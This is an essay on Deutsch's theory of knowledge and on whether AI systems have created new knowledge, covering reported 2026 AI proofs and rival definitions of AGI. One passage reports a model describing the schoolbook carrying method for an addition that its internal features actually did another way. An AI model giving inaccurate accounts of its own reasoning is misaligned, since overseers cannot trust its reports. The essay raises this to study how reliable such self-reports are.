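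This narrower claim is hard to test, because a species might be creative and show few signs of it. Deutsch thinks our own ancestors made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because they used their creativity to copy their elders faithfully. So even if orcas haven't invented much, that doesn't show they can't explain anything.

Machines are easier cases to examine. The post's author said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used only knowledge its programmers had put there. Commenters pointed to its successor AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules. The author replied that the programmers had still contributed the knowledge that playing against oneself works for chess but not for poetry. Another commenter described Adam and Eve, a pair of robot scientists that generate hypotheses about yeast, design experiments to rule out as many of them as possible,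 and run the experiments in an automated laboratory. The commenter said that the robots had discovered new information about a number of genes but would never play the piano.

If creating knowledge is all or nothing, then either these machines could in principle learn anything or they created no knowledge about yeast, and neither is very believable. A correct hypothesis about what a gene does is a small explanation, so Adam and Eve count even against the claim that only a universal explainer can create explanations. The obvious reply is that the programmers deserve the credit for the machines' discoveries.

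### Two sources of knowledge

Deutsch generally gives programmers the credit. He thinks only biological evolution and human minds create knowledge, at least in the known universe. Bruce Nielson, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, calls this the "two sources hypothesis" in *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge* and thinks it conflicts with Deutsch's own definition of knowledge.

Nielson begins with one of Deutsch's examples, a robot that learns to walk by genetic programming. A computer generates random control programs, tests how well each one makes the robot walk, and discards the worst. It then copies the best ones with random changes and repeats the process for many generations. The magazine Discover described a simulated figure that went through a similar process. After many failures, it walked across the screen like a real person, although no animator had shown it how.

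Another of Nielson's episodes, *The Constructor Theory of Knowledge*, gives Deutsch's criterion for knowledge as adapted information that causes itself to remain so. The robot's final program seems to meet this criterion, since it suits the robot's body and the ground, and engineers keep and copy it because it works. Yet it didn't come from biological evolution, and nobody thought of it.

Deutsch's answer is that the programmer supplied the knowledge by designing the algorithm. But someone can set a test without knowing what would pass it, just as they can know what a cure has to do without having one. Evolved programs also surprise the people who set the tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples. In one, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet on the ground for different fractions of the time. They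 assumed that it couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the algorithm found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. The researchers can hardly have supplied the knowledge of how to do something they thought was impossible.

*Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?* also uses the immune system as a case. The body makes immune cells whose receptors have a huge variety of largely random shapes. Cells that happen to bind to an invading virus multiply, and some of their descendants bind to it even better. A few survive for years and protect the person against a second infection. The information about how to recognise that virus came neither from the genes the person inherited nor from anyone's mind.

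In *Without Miracles*, Cziko treats the immune system as a process of selection, like biological evolution and human thought. Deutsch could agree and call it a case of evolution inside one body. But if every process of variation and selection counts as evolution, then the robot's program evolved too. Human thought might also count, on Popper's and Campbell's accounts, and the two sources would then become one. That there is only one source would still be a substantial claim about the world because, as *Universal Selection Theory* points out, we can easily imagine knowledge growing in other ways, such as by people passively absorbing it from experience.

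In *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge*, Nielson tries giving all the excluded cases a separate name, "simul-knowledge", and their own theory. That theory is the one Deutsch developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto, without any unstated extra conditions. So anyone who wants to exclude the robot has to state the extra condition. It can't be that knowledge must explain something, because Deutsch counts the information in genes as knowledge even though it explains nothing.

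A more promising condition is that the source must be open-ended. Evolution and human thought seem able to keep producing new kinds of things indefinitely, whereas the robot's algorithm has little left to do once the robot walks well, and an immune system only gets better at recognising invaders. But this is a difference between the processes, not between the information they produce. Deutsch could therefore say that evolution and human thought are the only open-ended sources of knowledge, but not that they are the only sources.

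### Why does Deutsch think nobody can write the program yet?

Programmers usually set a testable goal and improve a program until it meets that goal. Deutsch thinks they will have to abandon this method to create an AGI. Chess programs have improved by focusing more and more narrowly on moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could decide to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a different game, so nobody can list the right outputs in advance.

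Nobody can list the ideas it will need either. Deutsch gave Pinker the example of someone in 1900 who wanted to know how to produce all the electricity people would want in 2000. Part of the answer was in the properties of the uranium atom, which scientists had hardly explored. A machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

In *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the full version of Deutsch's 2012 essay, a commenter objected that creativity must be some form of search. Deutsch agrees in a broad sense, but thinks people also invent and revise what they are searching for. He suspects that a single idea could be all that is missing for AGI, and he told Naval that he could write one on his own computer if he knew how.

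Deutsch's account of human evolution weakens his argument against training a program towards a fixed goal. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped children copy complicated behaviour from their elders, and that the ability to innovate brought almost no benefit at the time. On this account, natural selection for one fairly specific task produced a completely general ability. If so, training a program to do one thing well might also produce an ability that nobody was testing for. Deutsch considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world, and he objects that this would cause vast suffering, but not that it couldn't work. His argument shows that nobody can specify an AGI's ideas in advance, but it doesn't show that nobody can train one.

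### Is the ability to create knowledge itself knowledge?

In his Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch reasons that humans have creativity and apes don't, so the information for how to achieve it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This is a little too quick, because those differences only work in combination with all the DNA the two species share, and a child may also need other people to develop creativity. But suppose he is right and we inherit a program for creativity. That program is useful information that natural selection favoured and that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. It is therefore knowledge by Deutsch's own definition, and our genes contain it just as a wolf's genes contain knowledge of how to run through a forest.

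Deutsch came close to this conclusion in his conversation with Pinker. Pinker had said that a universal computer couldn't hold a conversation or drive a car without a lot more equipment. Deutsch answered that it would mainly lack "the knowledge", and that the real problem was to create the knowledge needed to write the program. On this account, the difference between a blank computer and a person is a piece of knowledge, so creativity is not entirely separate from knowledge.

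But the program is different from the ability. A frozen sample of human DNA contains the program, if there is one, but it can't explain anything. Only a living person has the ability. Deutsch defines knowledge as information, and an ability is something that a person or machine can do, so the ability isn't knowledge by his definition, though intellectualists might say it is.

Unlike the program for creativity, the explanations that people create aren't in our DNA. Human DNA has changed very little in the past few thousand years, and no one could have found the theory of relativity in it. Deutsch made a similar point to Naval about pterodactyls, whose ability to fly was new when it evolved and wasn't hidden in their ancestors' DNA. The program for creativity is also a different kind of knowledge from the theory of relativity. The theory explains why apples fall, but our genes don't explain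 how creativity works, just as a wolf's genes don't explain how to avoid trees.

Deutsch can therefore keep a version of his contrast. People inherit knowledge that explains nothing, but it gives them the ability to create explanatory knowledge. This version also fits Popper's view that we are born with expectations. But it means that creativity depends on having one particular piece of knowledge, and that a machine could have an enormous amount of other knowledge without being creative.

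The same distinction makes it harder to give programmers the credit for everything their programs find. The 2017 post says of AlphaGo's programmers that "they expended the creativity". By that reasoning, evolution deserves the credit for relativity, because it produced the program that Albert Einstein inherited. Deutsch would surely object that relativity wasn't in Einstein's genes. But the way to walk on elbows wasn't in the code that the robot's programmers wrote, either. So Deutsch needs a different reason to deny that the robot's algorithm is creative. He has a good one, because the algorithm found a way to walk without explaining why it works. To apply that reason to another machine, we would have to examine its output and decide whether it explains anything.

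## Have AI systems created new knowledge?

The robot that learned to walk on its elbows produced no explanation of why this worked. In September 2025 Deutsch accepted a test for machines that do offer explanations. According to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, the publisher Mathias Döpfner connected Deutsch live from Oxford during a conversation in Berlin with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future language model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory physicists need to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model could also explain how it did this, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be a definitive test.

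Deutsch cares as much about the story behind a theory as about the theory itself. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and not about turning prompts into output. So to pass his test, a model has to solve the problem, have its own reason for choosing it, and give a true account of how it reached the solution.

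Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Deutsch can answer that the ability to explain is all or nothing, so one clear case of it is enough to show that a model is an AGI. Anyone who doubts that the ability is all or nothing could accept that GPT-8 had created new knowledge and still deny that it was an AGI.

### Proofs, an algorithm and a theory of gravity

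The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on one vertical line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed over about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) gives its length as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day.

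*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for three decades. This weakens the suspicion, which people can always raise, that AI companies advertise whichever famous problems happen to be easy for AI.

The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested using a long chain of "theta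 lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each lift takes the place of one more repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain needed about √X lifts.

The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself, much as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The problem had been open for decades when an internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that keeps no such part. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself, which produced the audit, also ran the formal version through three separate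 proof checkers.

In the same weeks Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published an algorithm that they could prove was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing weights, the old one must already have been this fast. In that case people already had the know-how, and the model added propositional knowledge.

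The result closest to Altman's example is the least settled. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page paper that proposes a way to quantise gravity in a universe without matter. VentureBeat reports that the theory is meant to reproduce Einstein's equations at low energies and the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. Other physicists dispute it. A proof checker can't be used to check whether a theory describes the real world, so agreement may take much longer than it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

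### Does a proof that nobody understands count?

No human could read the proof's 17 million lines of Lean. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs matter to mathematicians because people can grasp them, share them and check them without trusting anybody else. For most of history, someone who wanted to prove a theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true. The Clay Mathematics Institute also wants proofs to be understood. It will not pay its million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

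In the 1960s, Popper imagined a similar case in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. A computer prints books of logarithms, and nobody will ever look at many of the figures. He thought that every figure was still objective knowledge. By that standard, the Riemann proof was new knowledge on the day Alpöge released it, whether or not anyone understood it.

Deutsch asks for more, because creativity in his sense has to produce explanations. A proof can establish that a theorem is true and leave mathematicians with little idea why. This objection to the Riemann proof is already getting weaker, since Luke Sernau and his collaborators have rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines and readable accounts have begun to appear. If mathematicians decide that the chain of theta lifts is the reason the theorem holds, then the original proof already contained an important part of the explanation, and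 they found it by reading. If they have to invent new concepts to make sense of the proof, they will deserve more of the credit for the explanation.

Other results don't have this problem. The paper on invariant subspaces is five pages long. The spanning tree paper simplifies the model's ideas, which its authors understood well enough to do. Earlier in 2026, an amateur named Price used ChatGPT to solve a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had been working on for 60 years. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that everyone had begun with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Its write-up was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant, but according to Physics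 World, its approach led to a correct proof in less than a page.

Anyone who claims that no machine has created explanatory knowledge therefore has to say why a short proof that mathematicians understand and find illuminating isn't an explanation. Deutsch's definition doesn't restrict explanations to the physical world, though a follower of his could insist on that restriction.

### Who chose the problems?

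People chose most of them. Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He proposed combining two ideas, one of them new, that had worked together in a simpler setting, and steered Claude to a situation where they might work again. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was no expert in much of the mathematics it used. The quantum gravity paper is in Chandrasekaran's own field.

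In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, a member of Anthropic's staff who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

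Nobody had asked Claude for that theorem. While working on a task that Sumner set, Claude turned to a related question that it could answer, and it offered to write up the result as a paper. Claude chose its problem in a modest sense, much as a doctoral student does when a supervisor suggests the topic. This falls short of what Altman described, because Claude would not have been working on the zeta function without Sumner's request.

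Some people set a higher standard. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Olle Häggström (2026) recalls a colleague telling him that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that mathematicians take years to decide that a question is important, while AI systems had been doing research-level mathematics on their own for less than a year. His reply is fair, and the colleague's standard would also exclude nearly every human mathematician. Altman's test is easier in this respect because it concerns only why the model decided to work on a problem, which other people may have posed long ago.

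There is still some evidence of a gap between AI systems and people. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, judged in September that AI systems arguably did worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. The mathematician David Bessis thinks these are the parts of mathematics that matter. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes his second-best theorem, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state. Claude's theta lifts look like a contribution of this kind, because they gave repeated zeros a counterpart among the whole numbers. But Alpöge was already looking for a counterpart, so Alpöge and Claude share the credit.

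Choosing one's own problem may also matter less to creating knowledge than Deutsch's answer to Altman suggests. A chemist who finds a better glue on her employer's orders has created knowledge, even if she did not want to do the work. Choosing one's own motives may be part of being a person, which is what interests Deutsch, but whether someone has discovered anything is a separate question.

### Can a model tell the story of its discovery?

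Claude has written an account of how it found the August result and compiled a dated timeline of the Riemann proof, beginning on 6 October. Language models can easily write such accounts, with many memoirs and histories of science in their training data to imitate, but it is hard to know whether an account is true.

In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

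Human scientists' accounts of their discoveries aren't reliable either, as the doubts about Kekulé's snake show. With a model, there is at least more to check. Anthropic could count the ideas Claude had tried and the 2,400 commands its copies ran, and could trace what each copy contributed. Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 passed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Such a record can confirm which attempts came first and what the copies told each other, but not why a promising idea occurred to one copy and not to another. Nobody can explain why Kekulé had his idea either, so Altman's test would be unfair if it demanded more from a machine than from a person.

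### How much was already in the input?

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is new. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found answers already in print. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Tao had tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. When a model produces a forgotten proof, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether it found the proof independently or only retrieved it from its training data. Finding it independently would be creative in the psychologists' sense, which requires the product to be new only to its maker.

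A dispute over biology shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI system discovered something on its own. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search further than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude wasn't trained on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them.

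Both sides' reports could be entirely accurate, because two groups searching the same public databases for systems like CRISPR might well find the same one. An outsider would need the training data, prompts and search records to rule out the other explanations, and even a hint about where to look could have saved the agents most of the work. Even if the agents made the discovery without any help from the Copenhagen work, they had found that the enzymes exist but not what they do.

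Solutions to the most famous problems are better evidence of new knowledge, because they are unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the training data. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been there, somebody would almost certainly have claimed the million-dollar prize. Claude's August theorem did build on existing work. It combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by four other mathematicians, and copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already made the connection.

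### Experiments on images and research ideas

Image generators show more clearly how a machine can produce something that wasn't in its input. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. If it had learned to remove noise from its training images perfectly, it would only ever reproduce those images. *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains why real models don't just make copies. The networks in the study use only a small patch around each pixel, and treat patches the same way wherever they are in the image. Each patch comes to resemble part of some training image, but different patches can resemble different images. With 100 training images and 16 patches, there would be 100¹⁶, or 10³², combinations, although most would fail because neighbouring patches have to match.

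Kamb and Ganguli turned this explanation into a formula and used it to predict the individual images that trained networks would make from given noise. For typical images, the formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation, but only about 77% for networks that can also relate distant parts of an image. The explanation also accounts for the familiar fault of hands with six fingers, since such a hand can look right in every small patch.

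This is novelty by combination, and it exists only because the networks fail to learn their training images perfectly. That is oddly similar to Gaut's view that a creator has to be partly ignorant. We can't assume that language models find proofs in the same way, because a proof fails if its steps don't fit together, even when each one looks plausible, while a picture of a six-fingered hand is still a picture.

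Research ideas can also look good until somebody tries them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language processing to write proposals, and had a language model write others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. When reviewers read the resulting papers, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

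The first experiment tested whether ideas seemed new, and the second tested whether they were any good. Psychologists require both novelty and quality for creativity. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the systems of late 2026, so the scores are out of date. The method is still current, and judges who rate ideas without testing them may still overrate fluent ones.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found a different weakness, which was that language models from competing companies gave much the same answers. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers fell mainly into two groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. Si and colleagues had noticed something similar within a single model, where only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it produced on each topic were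 distinct.

Sameness is a serious problem if discovery works as Campbell thought, by varied guesses and selection. If a thousand copies of a model all think of a river, they have made only one guess. But if a proof checker or a good experiment can pick out the right answer, one unusual guess is enough, however many dull ones come with it. In the August experiment most of the ideas were useless, and Claude still got its theorem. No checker can select among guesses in poetry, or in choosing which questions to ask, so the lack of variety probably does more harm there.

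### Are language models more like libraries or minds?

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a technology "allowing humans to take advantage of information other humans have accumulated", like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that we shouldn't view them mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though nobody supposes that the market thinks.

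The mathematician Nestor Guillen applied this view to his own subject. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026), most of which he wrote in August, he asked how mathematicians should feel if they woke up to find that a language model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. He thought they should feel proud, because the ideas would have come from their community. Both things happened within three months. In September OpenAI released a proof that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. People argued bitterly about who deserved the credit, but Aaronson notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that they agreed the work built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Guillen took this as support for his view.

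It does show that the model depended on other people's work. But Newton did too, as does every mathematician who reads a paper, so such dependence can't be what separates a technology from a mind. The comparison with a library also fails, because a library with every paper on fluid flow and a perfect catalogue would never have produced the proof.

The comparison with a market fits the results of 2026 better than the comparison with a library, because a price is information that no single trader had. If cultural technologies can produce new information, language models can still be called cultural technologies despite those results. But the label then gives us no reason to expect limits on what they can discover, and people who found it reassuring in 2025 were probably thinking of the comparison with a library.

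Aaronson is impatient with people who keep finding new reasons why each achievement doesn't count, and some uses of the label deserve that impatience. Farrell and his co-authors make the better point that if a model's abilities come from an enormous number of people, it makes sense to ask who gets the credit and the money, and whether those people will go on producing what the models learn from. Daniel Litt makes a related point about mathematics, that a machine could answer all our questions without producing any human understanding of the answers.

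If both sides give up the words "mind", "agent" and "technology", they can agree that models have found proofs nobody had before, and that they couldn't have done it without centuries of human work. They can still disagree about what would happen if the supply of human ideas stopped. Lenat's program AM eventually stopped producing new ideas. A current model starts with far more knowledge, and can add every theorem it proves to that knowledge. Researchers could test whether it would also stop by running it for a year with a proof checker and no new human mathematics, then checking whether its later results still depended on ideas that people had before the year began.

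## What do people mean by artificial general intelligence?

A proof checker can confirm that a model has proved a famous theorem, but not that the model is an AGI. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to name AGI, thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

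### Where the term came from

The researchers who began using the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s hoped to build machines with all of our mental abilities. By 2000 people were also using it for chess programs and spam filters. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article about why people still won't call GPT-6 an AGI, some researchers who wanted to return to the original goal were planning a book in 2001 and couldn't agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody was happy with "Synthetic Intelligence". Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and they adopted it in 2002. Ben Goertzel, one of the book's editors, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase".

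The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone in AI had read it. Around 2005 he joined one of the group's online discussions and told them about his earlier use. Gubrud meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. A machine could meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it might do all the work with far less computing power than a brain has, or know a great deal but be of little use in a factory.

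People often confuse AGI with "strong AI", a term that the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980 for a view he rejected, that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind and understand. Strong AI concerns what goes on inside the machine, whereas most definitions of AGI concern what it can do. A machine that could do any office job would be an AGI by most definitions even if it understood nothing, which would be consistent with Searle's position. He would be wrong if a program truly understood a few children's stories, but that program wouldn't be an AGI if it could do nothing else. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* distinguishes both ideas from superintelligence, on the grounds that a conscious machine of average human intelligence would be an example of AGI and strong AI but not of superintelligence.

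Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If nurses' pay doubled overnight, nursing would make up more of the economy's valuable work, so a chatbot that can't nurse would be further from being an AGI even though it hadn't changed.

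Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) measure depth and breadth separately in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Depth is how well a system performs, and breadth is whether it does so on a narrow set of tasks or a wide range of non-physical ones. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or a little better. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The best chess programs are superhuman but narrow, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT was classed as "emerging AGI". "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The scheme doesn't include a fixed list of tasks that a system has to do.

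A third approach compares machines with the range of abilities that psychologists test in people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and make each worth 10 points. The theory grew partly out of Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence.

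| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 already scored 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge, so by this definition knowing a lot is only a small part of being an AGI. GPT-5 gained most of its extra points in reasoning, mathematics, hearing and vision.

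GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they couldn't keep learning from experience. A model with this defect could still score 90 in total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system is generally intelligent at all if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next, and thinks it's a mistake to weight every ability equally. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If that is right, a system's lowest score would be a better summary than its total, and by that measure GPT-5 would be no better than GPT-4.

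Scoring 100 also seems to require more than meeting the definition does. The sample questions include one on the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would get both wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than having a degree.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills leads to a fourth kind of test. A fifth follows from Deutsch's view that an AGI would be a person, able to create explanations and choose its own problems. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these approaches measure different things, so their results can't be competing estimates of one quantity. For example, a machine could score low on learning efficiency and still do most of the economy's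 work, and both measurements would be correct.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, gives a different answer for almost every definition.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can do many things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes | Agüera y Arcas thinks chatbots met this standard by 2023 |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Probably | It is strong in mathematics, science and software, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
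| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and OpenAI gave no result on GDPval, its own test of such work |
| Has every ability of a well-educated adult | Probably not | It doesn't build up what it learns from one task to the next |
| Learns new skills efficiently | Partly | It needs few moves to learn a new game, but had an enormous amount of training |
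| Creates explanations and chooses its own problems | Not shown | People choose most of its problems |
| Has all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | No | Current systems still fail at some basic tasks |

The last definition comes from the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Legg helps to run. Constantin reports that the institute expects the remaining gaps to close soon. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

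EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on Astra's test scores that a GDPval result was missing. This matters because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of work. Even with a result, someone would have to decide how reliable a system must be to count as outperforming a person. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but only for about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. A mathematician can use a proof checker to discard the failures, but an accountant's clients have no such check, so with the same abilities Astra might outperform people at mathematics and still be too unreliable to employ as an accountant.

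Agüera y Arcas sets the bar so low because he thinks that predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that it opens up an unlimited range of other tasks. In Musser's article he says, "We got AGI when we started to have language". Language and reasoning can be separate in humans, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or compose music, but he thinks they aren't separate in language models. Joscha Bach, another researcher from the early AGI community, replies that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn better. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree about everything that Astra has read and can do, but only Bach cares how it acquired its abilities.

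### The argument that AGI is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues had argued that AGI already exists. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that people ask too much of machines. We think individual humans have general intelligence, even though no one knows everything or is good at every subject. They add that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

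Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The first requires a system to hold an ordinary conversation. Researchers at UC San Diego had found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second requires expert performance, such as a gold medal in an olympiad or PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached these first two levels. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they said we don't demand of people either. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis that November arguably comes close to the third level, so the evidence for their conclusion is much stronger than when they wrote.

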